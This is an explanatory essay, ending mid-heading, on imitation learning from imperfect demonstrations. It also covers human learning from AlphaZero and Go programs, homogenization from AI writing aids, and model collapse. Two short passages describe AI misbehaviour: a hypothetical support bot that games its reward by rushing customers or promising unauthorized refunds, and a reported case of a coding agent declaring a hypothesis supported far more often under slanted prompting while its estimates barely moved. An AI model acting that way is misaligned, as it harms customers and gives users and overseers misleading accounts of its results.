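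Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) found in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that learning from outcomes beats copying when rewards are rare, such as only at the end of a task, or when the demonstrations are noisy. On long tasks, a program that learned from outcomes in sufficiently noisy data could even beat one that copied experts. Noise helps because it shows what happens after different actions in similar situations.

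Human recordings have been harder for these methods. One of them, BCQ, succeeded only 14.0% of the time on robomimic's full Square set, compared with 52.7% for plain cloning. Mandlekar and colleagues also had one operator record a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions, with the failures made by throwing a can outside the bin. BCQ succeeded 44.7% of the time and plain cloning 64.0%, even though the outcomes should have made the right action obvious. But BCQ clearly beat cloning on data from partly trained programs. A likely difficulty with human recordings is that these methods can overestimate the value of actions that hardly anyone tried, whereas cloning stays close to what people did.

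Newer robot models combine the two approaches. The model in *π\*0.6* (2025) learns by imitation but also receives a flag for whether each action was better or worse than expected in its situation. According to *ExToken* (2026), a separate network first learns to predict how well a run will go, and its predictions determine the flags. The model can therefore learn from poor runs, including its own, without treating every action in them as a failure.

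### Working out who is skilled

If nobody has labelled the operators or the results, a program can try to infer each operator's skill from what they do. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) describes a method that searches for the policy and the skill levels that together make the recordings most probable. The method allows a person to be skilled in one situation and not in another, but it treats poor performance as random noise, so it isn't suited to people who repeat the same mistake.

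Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, allow for consistent mistakes. They assume that everyone draws on the same good policy and the same poor one, in different proportions:

recordings of person *i* = α<sub>i</sub> × good behaviour + (1 − α<sub>i</sub>) × poor behaviour

The program learns to predict who produced each recorded action. If one person's skill level, α, is 0.9 and another's is 0.1, and both recorded equally much, there is a 90% chance that a good action came from the first person. The program starts with random skill levels, uses them to score every action, recalculates the skill levels from the scores, and repeats. This would fail if everyone were equally skilled, because nothing would separate good actions from poor ones.

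The method sorts actions into two groups but doesn't identify which group is good, so an expert has to check a few examples. The researchers used five, and one worked about as well. They also set the share of actions to treat as good to match the true share in the data. When the true share was 10%, using 20% instead cut the score on one task from 5,932 to 1,757. Using 5% barely lowered the score, so a low guess is safer when the true share is unknown.

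Pan and colleagues tested the method on four simulated bodies that learn to move, such as a four-legged "ant". Their six demonstrators were artificial mixtures of a fully trained program and a partly trained one. The mixing weight, α, ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other. The table compares the learner with the best demonstrator, whose score is the average of the two programs' published scores, weighted by α.

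| Simulated body | Best demonstrator (α = 0.9) | Learner | Best demonstrator (α = 0.15) | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,216 | 6,085 | 2,091 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 14,756 | 8,751 | 5,818 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 310 | 305 | 86 | 195 |
| Walker2d | 5,130 | 3,959 | 1,317 | 2,962 |

The learner beat its best demonstrator every time when all the demonstrators were poor, but never when one of them was good. It also never matched the fully trained program, which scored 6,766 on Ant and 15,948 on HalfCheetah. That program is equivalent to Cunningham's highest bar, the best source at every moment.

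The learner reached this result through practice as well as copying. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, write that imitators aren't generally meant to outperform the expert, and that the exceptions rely on some additional mechanism, which here is practice. The learner practised in the simulator for 200 rounds of 15,000 steps. That is 3 million steps, 100 times the 30,000 in the recordings. It never saw the true reward and practised only to raise the score given by its own scoring program. Practice alone doesn't explain the result, since three rival methods that also used practice scored below 1,500 on Ant with the poor demonstrators.

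Real operators don't share one good policy and one poor one, so people's recordings would probably be harder to sort.

### Judging each step

Even a clumsy run usually contains good stretches. An operator might miss a block, back off, line up the gripper again and pick it up. A robot trained on the whole run learns the miss along with the recovery, but dropping the run loses the recovery. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, tried to separate the good stretches from the bad by estimating how close the robot is to finishing at each moment, as a value *V* from 0 to 1.

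A common way to train such an estimate is to assume steady progress, so that a moment halfway through a successful run has a value of 0.5. That gives a fumble at the halfway point the same value as a good grasp. Qin and colleagues therefore had people mark the moment at which each correction begins. Around that moment, the program learns that the value should be lower than shortly before or shortly after. For each pair of moments, the penalty is

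−log σ((*V*<sub>better</sub> − *V*<sub>worse</sub>) / *c*)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *c* sets how sharp the comparison is. The penalty is small if the program ranks the two moments correctly and grows if it has them the wrong way round.

The robot then copies each short stretch of movement with a weight that depends on how much the value rose. A stretch with an average rise gets a weight of 0.5. The weight rises to 1 at two standard deviations above the average and falls to 0 at two below. If the average rise and the standard deviation are both 0.02, a stretch that raises the value by 0.06 gets a weight of 1, and one that lowers it by 0.02 gets a weight of 0.

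On four tasks with a real robot arm, this method succeeded in 80% of attempts. Plain cloning succeeded in 41%, and the same weighting succeeded in 63% when it used a value based on steady progress. In a separate check, the method gave mistakes that people had marked an average weight of 0.11, compared with 0.54 under the steady-progress estimate. Each robot had only 20 attempts per task, but the ranking was the same on all four tasks. Qin and colleagues didn't test a robot that learned from the same runs with both the mistakes and the recoveries cut out, so part of the gain may come just from copying fewer mistakes.

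A single number can't tell a robot how to improve. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, used short written critiques that state how far the task has got, whether the action is good and how to correct it. A small language model learns to write the critique that fits each situation and action, from good and poor runs alike. The robot then copies expert runs with an extra penalty:

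max(0, log P(expert's critique | expert's action) − log P(expert's critique | robot's action))

If the expert's critique has a probability of 0.8 given the expert's action but only 0.2 given the robot's, the penalty is log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.4. The penalty is zero when the critique is equally probable given either action.

Across eight tasks, robots that cloned the expert runs succeeded 72% of the time on average, compared with 79% for robots trained with critiques. Reducing each critique to a single score lowered the average to 73%, and reducing it to a few categories lowered it to 74%. On a task of putting a lid on a box, critiques raised success from 55% to 80%. Success was only 56% when the critiques were randomly shuffled, so the gain depended on their content.

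For each task, the researchers wrote rules that produce these critiques from measurements such as the distance to an object. They therefore had to put into words what good performance looks like, which Polanyi thought experts often can't do. When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the critiques instead, success on the lid task with the same small language model was again only 55%.

### What poor runs add

Poor demonstrations can help a robot by covering more situations. In the Square task, adding 100 runs by inexperienced operators raised the success rate of cloning with memory by 7 points, almost as much as the 8 points from adding 100 runs by adequate operators. The inexperienced operators' runs are still a poor substitute for good data, since 200 runs by one experienced operator gave a success rate of 84.0%.

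Poor runs also contain recoveries, which skilled operators seldom need to show, and they provide contrast. Without that contrast, Pan and colleagues' program couldn't find the good actions, and Yang and colleagues' language model would have no examples of bad ones.

Poor demonstrations do the most harm when the model cannot tell them from good ones, when they make up most of the data, or when the task is long enough for one copied mistake to lead to others. A selection method can also favour poor demonstrations by accident. Xu and colleagues tested one that selects for variety, and it took 51 of its 75 Square demonstrations from the inexperienced operators. The robot trained on this selection succeeded 41.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% when the demonstrations were chosen at random.

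The same pattern appears outside robotics. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) studied records of decisions by students using tutoring software and by hospital staff. Adding poor records without ranking them made the models worse, but the poor records became useful when they were ranked by quality. Giving credit to individual decisions within a record worked better still.

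### Where the support assistant fits

The support assistant's developer gave more weight to chats from top agents. The company had already identified these agents, so nobody needed to infer skill from the records. The developer may have used the outcome labels for filtering, weighting or return conditioning.

The labels apply to whole chats or whole people, so the weight given to a diagnostic question may have depended more on how the chat ended than on whether the question was useful. Only the later training for tone and documentation links seems to have scored single replies, and it didn't measure whether a reply helped solve the problem. A developer could try something like Qin and colleagues' method by marking the messages in which agents realise they have misunderstood the problem and change course.

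One of the labels was how long the chat took. Selecting chats by this label would resemble choosing robot runs by their length, which works on robomimic because every run succeeds, so a short one is efficient. Some support chats fail, so their length is useful only alongside the label for whether the agent solved the problem.

Pan and colleagues' approach would be much harder to transfer to customer support. Their learner took 3 million practice steps, many of them bad, and a support company can't let a model practise like that on its customers. The company would need simulated customers who react to wrong answers as real ones do.

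## Grandmasters learning from a program that had no human teacher

Nearly every model discussed so far learned its task from records of somebody else doing it. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, started with only the rules and no human games. It played against itself and adjusted its play according to who won. It became far stronger than any person, so even the best human players can now learn by imitating it.

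AlphaZero rediscovered much of what people knew about chess through practice. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the trained network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that human players didn't have, then tried to teach them to world champions.

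### Finding ideas inside the program

Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and picks one line of play over the others. Its network turns every position along the way into a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues looked for another list, *v*, that scores the chosen line at least as high as a rejected one at every step *t*:

*v* · *z*<sub>t</sub>(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub>(rejected)

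As in the formula for cosine similarity, the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. Of the lists that meet the condition, the researchers took the one whose numbers have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. (A list of all zeros would meet the condition as written, so the chosen line presumably has to score higher by some margin.) Each *v* is a candidate concept, something the good plan has more of, such as space for White's pieces. To focus on ideas AlphaZero learned late, they used positions in which two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves.

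Many candidate concepts were already familiar or applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could help an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. This student trained to copy the finished version's moves in some of those positions, then was tested on new ones. The test removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts whose results the paper plots, 50 rounds of copying improved the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play would have.

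A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and tried to rebuild each *v* from the patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original ones. But a concept could pass this test even if someone had already thought of it.

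### Puzzles for four world champions

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further along the same diagonal, so that Black can chase it back with a pawn. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, although White seems to waste a move. This lets White later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of four afterwards.

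Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept but warned that their explanation may be incomplete. The grandmasters had to work it out from examples, much like Polanyi's medical student at the bedside.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

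The paper gives the fourth gain as 6 points, which doesn't match the scores. The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. If each puzzle counts as an independent test, the margin of error on that 22-point rise is about 18 points.

The grandmasters did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but with that pattern of results it must be at least 0.3, because the score on each concept can change only by a whole number of puzzles. The gain is still probably more than luck, though the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

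More seriously, the study describes no control group. After seeing several surprising answers, a grandmaster might simply start to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that players this good already look for less obvious moves. They could have tested for this effect by having other grandmasters study AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions. They did make this comparison for the student program, which learned less from random positions.

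The scoring also counts a move as right only if it matches AlphaZero's. It doesn't show whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

### A discovery that outlasted the machines

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) did have a control group in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, though their participants were not experts and the task was much simpler. Players made ten moves through a network of links that gained or lost them points. The best plan was to accept small losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. A program that practised on 1,000 networks found this plan in under five minutes. One of the 600 participants in the 15 all-human groups discovered it.

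Another 15 groups began with five people and three trained programs. Four more generations followed, each with eight people. Each newcomer chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, knowing the players' scores but not which of them were programs. In nine of the groups, people in every later generation used the plan, although only the first of those generations could watch the programs. The plan died out in the other six.

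In each generation after the first, about 30 to 50% of the people in these mixed groups also described the plan in writing, which means many of them understood it. The researchers designed the task to make the plan hard to find and easy to copy, so we can't infer from the experiment how often such discoveries turn up in real work.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional games of Go, in which two players place stones on a board to surround territory, provide evidence from real competition. AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and from 2017 players could use public programs that also outplayed the best professionals. Players can't use a program during a professional game, so any improvement has to come from what they have learned.

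*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared professionals' moves from 2015 to 2019 with the moves chosen by the program Leela Zero. It measured the gap between Leela Zero's estimated chance of winning after its own choice and after the player's, so estimates of 52% and 49% give a gap of 3 percentage points. Over a player's first 15 moves, the gap averaged about 2.5 points before strong programs became public, then shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%.

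The best players improved almost as much as the weakest. The gap shrank by up to 45% for the top tenth and up to 49% for the bottom fifth. At the software-support firm, the top fifth of agents gained almost nothing from an assistant that gave extra weight to chats like their own. The likely reason is that even the best Go players had something to learn from the programs. Choi and colleagues also found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than the professionals.

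The comparison with the support firm isn't exact. Its agents worked with suggestions on the screen, while the Go players studied beforehand and played alone. Professional players also have more reason to study than agents answering payroll questions do.

Choi and colleagues had no group of players without access to the programs. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, found that Korean professionals who had no access because of military service didn't improve, but these players may also have had less time to practise.

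Shin and colleagues' main finding is that professionals hardly improved in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee, even though they could study its moves. They improved after open programs let them try any move and see how it changed the chance of winning. The researchers conclude that access to a program's reasoning matters more than seeing its actions. Another explanation is that the open programs gave players unlimited feedback on their own ideas, whereas AlphaGo's games were only demonstrations. The chess grandmasters apparently did learn from demonstrations, but those were sorted by concept.

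The improvement was mostly in the first 50 moves, with no visible gain from move 51 to move 140. Some of it may therefore come from memorised openings.

Other research suggests that AI changed professional play less than this, or that the change began earlier. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers more than 118,000 games since 1600 and finds that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in players' choice of opening moves. But the analysis focuses on the first two moves, so it would miss better decisions later in the game.

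In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. Professionals now leave more of these connected fights open, as the programs do, but the trend began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues link its start to early programs such as Crazy Stone. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Choi and colleagues' finding that Crazy Stone didn't help. Part of the change may have come from the players themselves.

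### Trying what nobody has tried

Training discourages a pure imitator from choosing actions missing from its records, because any probability it gives them increases its penalty. Giving more weight to records with good outcomes doesn't help, because an action that nobody took has no record to weight. A program that learns by practice can try such an action and learn from the result.

Brinkmann and colleagues' program used a method called deep Q-learning. A neural network estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each attempt, training moves the estimate towards

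*r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward the program has just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the value of the best next action, *a*′. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose one link loses 50 points but leads to a link worth 400, while another earns 20 points and leads to a link worth 20. If γ is 1 and the game ends after two moves, the estimates for the first and second links settle at 350 and 40. A program that sometimes moves at random will eventually try the first link and learn to prefer it, even if every person avoided it.

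Learning entirely by practice can take millions of attempts. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the process by starting from imperfect demonstrations. Their records contain only the situations an expert passed through, so the program explores to work out which actions the expert took. It keeps comparing the expert's guidance with its own experience and follows whichever looks more useful, so it can benefit from the expert early on without having to repeat the expert's mistakes later. It earned up to 130% more reward than a standard deep Q-learning program, which had no demonstrations. This comparison doesn't measure how far the method surpassed the expert.

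Today's large language models also combine copying and practice. They first learn to predict human text, then practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or code that has to pass tests. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that succeed. By 2026, models trained this way had proved mathematical results that human experts had not.

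Imitation alone doesn't explain such a proof, because the model also learned from the results of its own attempts. But what it can learn from practice depends on what it learned from imitation. If a model that has only imitated solves a practice problem 1% of the time, 100 attempts will include at least one success 63% of the time, which gives training a success to reinforce. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, it will almost certainly learn nothing from 100. To estimate how much imitation contributed, researchers could give the same problem to the model as it was before practice and allow it a very large number of attempts.

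### Does imitation have a ceiling?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, wrote an essay called *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. The Canadian AI institute Amii's page *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes the shift they have in mind, from learning solely from human data to learning from a system's own interactions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis likewise write that, without a reward or other correction, imitation is limited by the quality of the demonstrations.

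The Go program AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0 in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that a few months later it lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing itself. This shows that a program can go far beyond human play without learning from human games. The score doesn't measure how much human games had held AlphaGo Master back, because the two programs also differed in other ways.

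A model trained by imitation can outperform the best single source it learned from. Chess programs that copied weak players outplayed them, and Abreu and colleagues' model could answer some questions that none of its experts could. Beheim cites a related view of AI as a social technology that lets people use what others have accumulated. On this view, a model that draws on millions of people could be extremely useful without discovering anything new. Beheim thinks this view probably fits the 2016 version of AlphaGo, which trained on human games, but not the later programs that learned without them.

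In games, the evidence favours Sutton and Silver. A game has a clear winner, and a program can lose a million times without hurting anyone. Customer support has neither advantage. A program rewarded for short chats might learn to rush customers away, and one rewarded for satisfaction might promise refunds that the company doesn't allow. It would also have to make its mistakes on real or simulated customers. Until a company can solve these problems, copying its best agents is probably the safer way to train an assistant.

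## When everyone follows the same suggestions

An assistant that copies a firm's best agents gives much the same advice to everyone who does the job. Critics worry that this will make workers more alike, which they often call homogenization. People use the word for three different changes: the performance gap between strong and weak workers shrinks, their output becomes more similar, or they settle on fewer methods.

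Suppose two support agents often deal with payrolls that won't run. Rosa checks the bank details first and solves nine cases in ten. Tom checks the tax settings first and solves only five, because he often mistypes account numbers. A tool that only flagged mistyped numbers might raise Tom to eight and leave Rosa at nine. The gap would shrink from four cases to one, though both would still write and work as before. If the tool instead rewrote their messages in the same cheerful English, their chats would look more alike, but Tom would still mistype numbers and check the tax settings first.

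At the support firm, the performance gap between strong and weak agents narrowed and their chats became more similar. Most employers would welcome the smaller gap and wouldn't mind the similar wording. It would be riskier if agents also came to use fewer methods for solving problems, but nobody counted the methods they used. If every agent checks the bank details first and a software update makes that check useless, they all get stuck on the same day and nobody is trying anything else.

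### Better stories that resemble one another

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One randomly chosen group wrote unaided, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, before learning whether the writers had had help.

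| Compared with unaided writers | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (such as suitability for the readers and for publication) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, out of 100 | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The performance gap shrank as well. Before writing, everyone took a short creativity test in which they listed ten words as different from one another as possible. People with low scores gained the most from the ideas, while high scorers hardly gained at all. When low scorers could use up to five ideas, raters judged their stories as much as 10.7% more novel and 26.6% better written, which put them level with the high scorers.

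The rise in similarity is unlikely to be chance, but it's hard to say whether a reader would notice it. Doshi and Hauser point out that 0.87 points is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of the unaided stories' scores, but that range is a poor basis for comparison because it depends on the two most extreme stories. The cause is clearer, because stories by people who could get AI ideas were about 5% closer to those ideas than unaided stories were. The writers had partly built on what GPT-4 gave them.

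Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by taking the AI's idea, but readers as a group get a narrower choice of stories.

### Indian and American writers with one autocomplete

Autocomplete can affect every sentence a person writes, whereas a story idea is given only once. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and then an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time to just over half of them.

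The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts also became more alike within each country, but by less. The statistical tests make these results look more certain than they are, because they treat every pair of texts as a separate observation, and the 2,784 pairs of unaided texts come from just 53 people.

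Similarity alone doesn't show who moved towards whom, which was also a problem in the support study. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared each country's assisted texts with the other's unassisted ones. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing towards unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. Both shifts are small, and they are what you would expect if everyone moved towards GPT-4o's style and that style was closer to the Americans' to begin with.

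A program trained to guess the writer's country was right about 82.9% of the unassisted emails but only 60% of the assisted ones. Always guessing India would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails, so they gave the program almost no clues to the writer's country. There were only 65 assisted emails, so the 60% figure is rough. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the errors flagged by a grammar checker fell similarly for both countries.

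Some of the content changed too. Unassisted Indian writers described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while assisted ones wrote more about family gatherings and warmth. GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. Sushi was the favourite in three of the 36 assisted Indian essays and none of the 24 unassisted ones, which hints at an effect but could easily be chance.

Indians who received suggestions also used a wider range of words within each text, so a person's writing can evidently become more varied while the group's becomes more uniform. The suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans.

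### How alike are the models' answers?

Following a model's suggestions need not make people alike if each person gets a different one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models vary their answers by putting 100 open-ended requests to each of more than 70 language models, 50 times per request. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". A firm that wants more varied suggestions may not get them just by switching to another supplier.

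Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the scores need a better comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same request will score far higher because they share a subject and a format. Jiang and colleagues themselves call the unrelated pairs a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically score about 0.7, and 20 to 32% exceed 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of same-request pairs exceed 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggests.

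Jiang and colleagues report that metaphors for time fall into two main groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues disagree. They had a language model label 2,150 of the original answers, and found a river in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%. The rest used rarer comparisons. The answers are more concentrated than two equal groups would be, but the rarer comparisons mean that the models can produce other ideas without further training.

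Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so a model could produce it constantly just by copying people faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers online but didn't use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also tried rewording the request, for example by asking for an unexpected image. Among answers that could be sorted by idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. But many more answers were too hard to sort, and the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

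### A pilot can hide the loss

How much variety a whole workforce loses depends on how many people use the tool. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, define diversity as the average difference between two people's work. If a share *x* of people use the assistant, diversity is

*D*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)²·*D*<sub>unaided</sub> + *x*²·*D*<sub>assisted</sub> + 2*x*(1 − *x*)·*D*<sub>between</sub>

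The three terms cover the possible pairs: two unaided people, two assisted people, and one of each. Suppose unaided people differ from one another by 0.6 on average, assisted people by only 0.4, and an unaided person from an assisted one by 0.7. With nobody using the tool, diversity is 0.6. With 30% of people using it, diversity rises to 0.62, because assisted work differs more from unaided work than unaided work differs from itself. With everyone using it, diversity falls to 0.4. A firm that measured diversity during a small pilot could conclude that the tool was increasing it, then lose a third of it in the full rollout.

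Nguyen and colleagues collected 50 answers for each of eight creative tasks under 11 arrangements. In one task, people suggested why the stars might be disappearing one by one. The researchers then mixed assisted and unaided answers to simulate different levels of use, so they did not observe people deciding whether to adopt the tool. Diversity fell the most when simulated users copied a single model's answer, which also raised quality the most and reduced effort the most. Diversity fell less when people edited the model's draft or had the model finish theirs.

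The studies differ on whether answers are more diverse when people supply the ideas or when they do the writing. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, diversity was higher when the model supplied ideas and people wrote the answer than when people supplied ideas and the model wrote it. For the star puzzle and similar tasks, people who wrote from the model's ideas produced even more diverse answers than people working alone. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for metaphors. Writers who received AI ideas produced the most uniform set, while those who had AI polish their own ideas produced metaphors about as diverse as those of unaided writers.

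The tasks may explain this. A metaphor is mostly its idea, so once the model has suggested one, such as a river, the writer has little left to vary. Polishing an answer with a model also changes it less than having the model write the whole thing. And similarity scores reflect both ideas and wording, so different ideas can look alike when a model writes everyone's final text. It would be more useful for a support firm to know whether its agents still reach different diagnoses than whether their sentences match.

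Another remedy is to vary the assistant. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the single model with five models and a range of personas (descriptions of the character a model should write as), and diversity improved in most arrangements. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), which extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots from ten AI personas, argues that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same setup rather than from the technology itself. Varying the assistant suits story plots better than tax advice, where a firm wants everyone to give the same correct answer.

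### Fewer methods, or just fewer bad ones?

There is less evidence about methods. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. The players improved, but their openings became more alike. Some of that convergence could be good, because variety also falls when players abandon losing openings. One would need to know how good the abandoned openings were to tell whether anything valuable disappeared.

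Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found no overall loss of variety when AI did the work alone. They gave two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, data that 73 human research teams had already used to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times from scratch. Codex tried about 18 statistical models per run and Claude Code about 53, compared with 16 per team in a sample of 20 human teams. The agents' results were mostly similar to the human teams'.

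An agent can try more models without using more methods. Codex used one standard type of regression in 95% of its runs and never used a common alternative, whereas Claude Code used each in 70% of its runs. Even with this variety, when prompted to look for results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, though its estimates hardly changed. If everyone in an office gave an agent the same slanted instructions, varied methods would do little to prevent them from getting the same slanted conclusion.

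### How the commonest answer hides a better one

Low-temperature sampling lets a model outperform the people it copied when they make different mistakes, because the right answer is then the most common one. But the method also removes everything uncommon, including good ideas that few people have had.

Suppose a payroll error has a standard fix that 60% of agents suggest and that works 80% of the time. Another 5% suggest a newer fix that works 95% of the time, and the remaining 35% suggest fixes that never work. Without an assistant, agents solve 53% of these cases. If they all follow a model that always suggests the most common fix, they solve 80%, but none of them will try the newer fix.

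Keeping only the solved chats raises the newer fix's share from just 5% to 9%, so the standard fix is still far more common. To favor the newer fix, a model has to compare how often each reply succeeds, as offline reinforcement learning does. This comparison needs enough examples, and every new solution starts out with very few. If only two agents have tried a fix and both succeeded, they may just have been lucky.

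For now, the safeguard is an agent who ignores the suggestion when they know a better fix. This keeps the fix in use and leaves a record that the next version of the model can learn from.

### Training on chats the assistant helped write

At the support firm, top agents came to accept suggestions as readily as everyone else, even though the quality of their chats fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that later versions of the assistant may therefore have fewer original solutions to learn from and become worse at new problems. The size of the loss depends on which suggestions the experts accept, and the loss is very small if they paste greetings but write their own diagnoses.

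The researchers found no decline during their study, judging by the similar gains of agents who started later with a newer version. This is only mildly reassuring because the data cover less than a year after the main rollout began, and an average over all chats would hardly change if the model became worse only at rare problems. The product was also fairly stable, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that an assistant could hold workers back by promoting outdated practices where conditions change quickly. A better test would compare successive versions on problems that customers had just begun to report.

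Research on model collapse deals with a more extreme case, in which models learn from other models' output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on human text, then trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output. The models got steadily worse. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in each round of training made the damage much smaller.

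Rare content disappears first. If 1% of replies to a problem use an unusual fix, and the next model learns from 100 of the previous model's replies, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fix. In that case, the fix can't come back unless a person supplies it again.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that developers don't usually throw away their old data. When they added each round's output to the earlier data instead of replacing it, the models didn't collapse. Their analysis of a simple statistical model shows why. If each round replaces the data, it adds the same amount of random error as the round before, so the total grows as 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. If the data accumulate, the second round supplies only half of them and the third only a third, so the squared errors add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, a sum that never exceeds 1.65.

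Workplace records are in between, because agents still write many of the replies. Suppose agents originally use three good replies 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and a model samples at a temperature of 0.5. If each new version learns only from the previous version's output, the rarest reply falls to 2.2% and then to 0.07%. If agents write 60% of the replies and keep to their old habits, it falls to 6.9% and then 6.4%, and cannot fall below 6%. But agents who learn from the assistant won't keep to their old habits, so this minimum may fall too.

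Support chats also contain information that no model produced. Customers write their own messages, and the outcome labels show whether the advice worked. A developer could preserve more of this information by keeping chats from before the assistant arrived, though these become outdated as tax rules and software change. It could also give less weight to pasted replies, which it already detects to measure adherence, or withhold suggestions in a small random share of chats to keep recording how agents work without help.

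### Should top workers be paid for their records?

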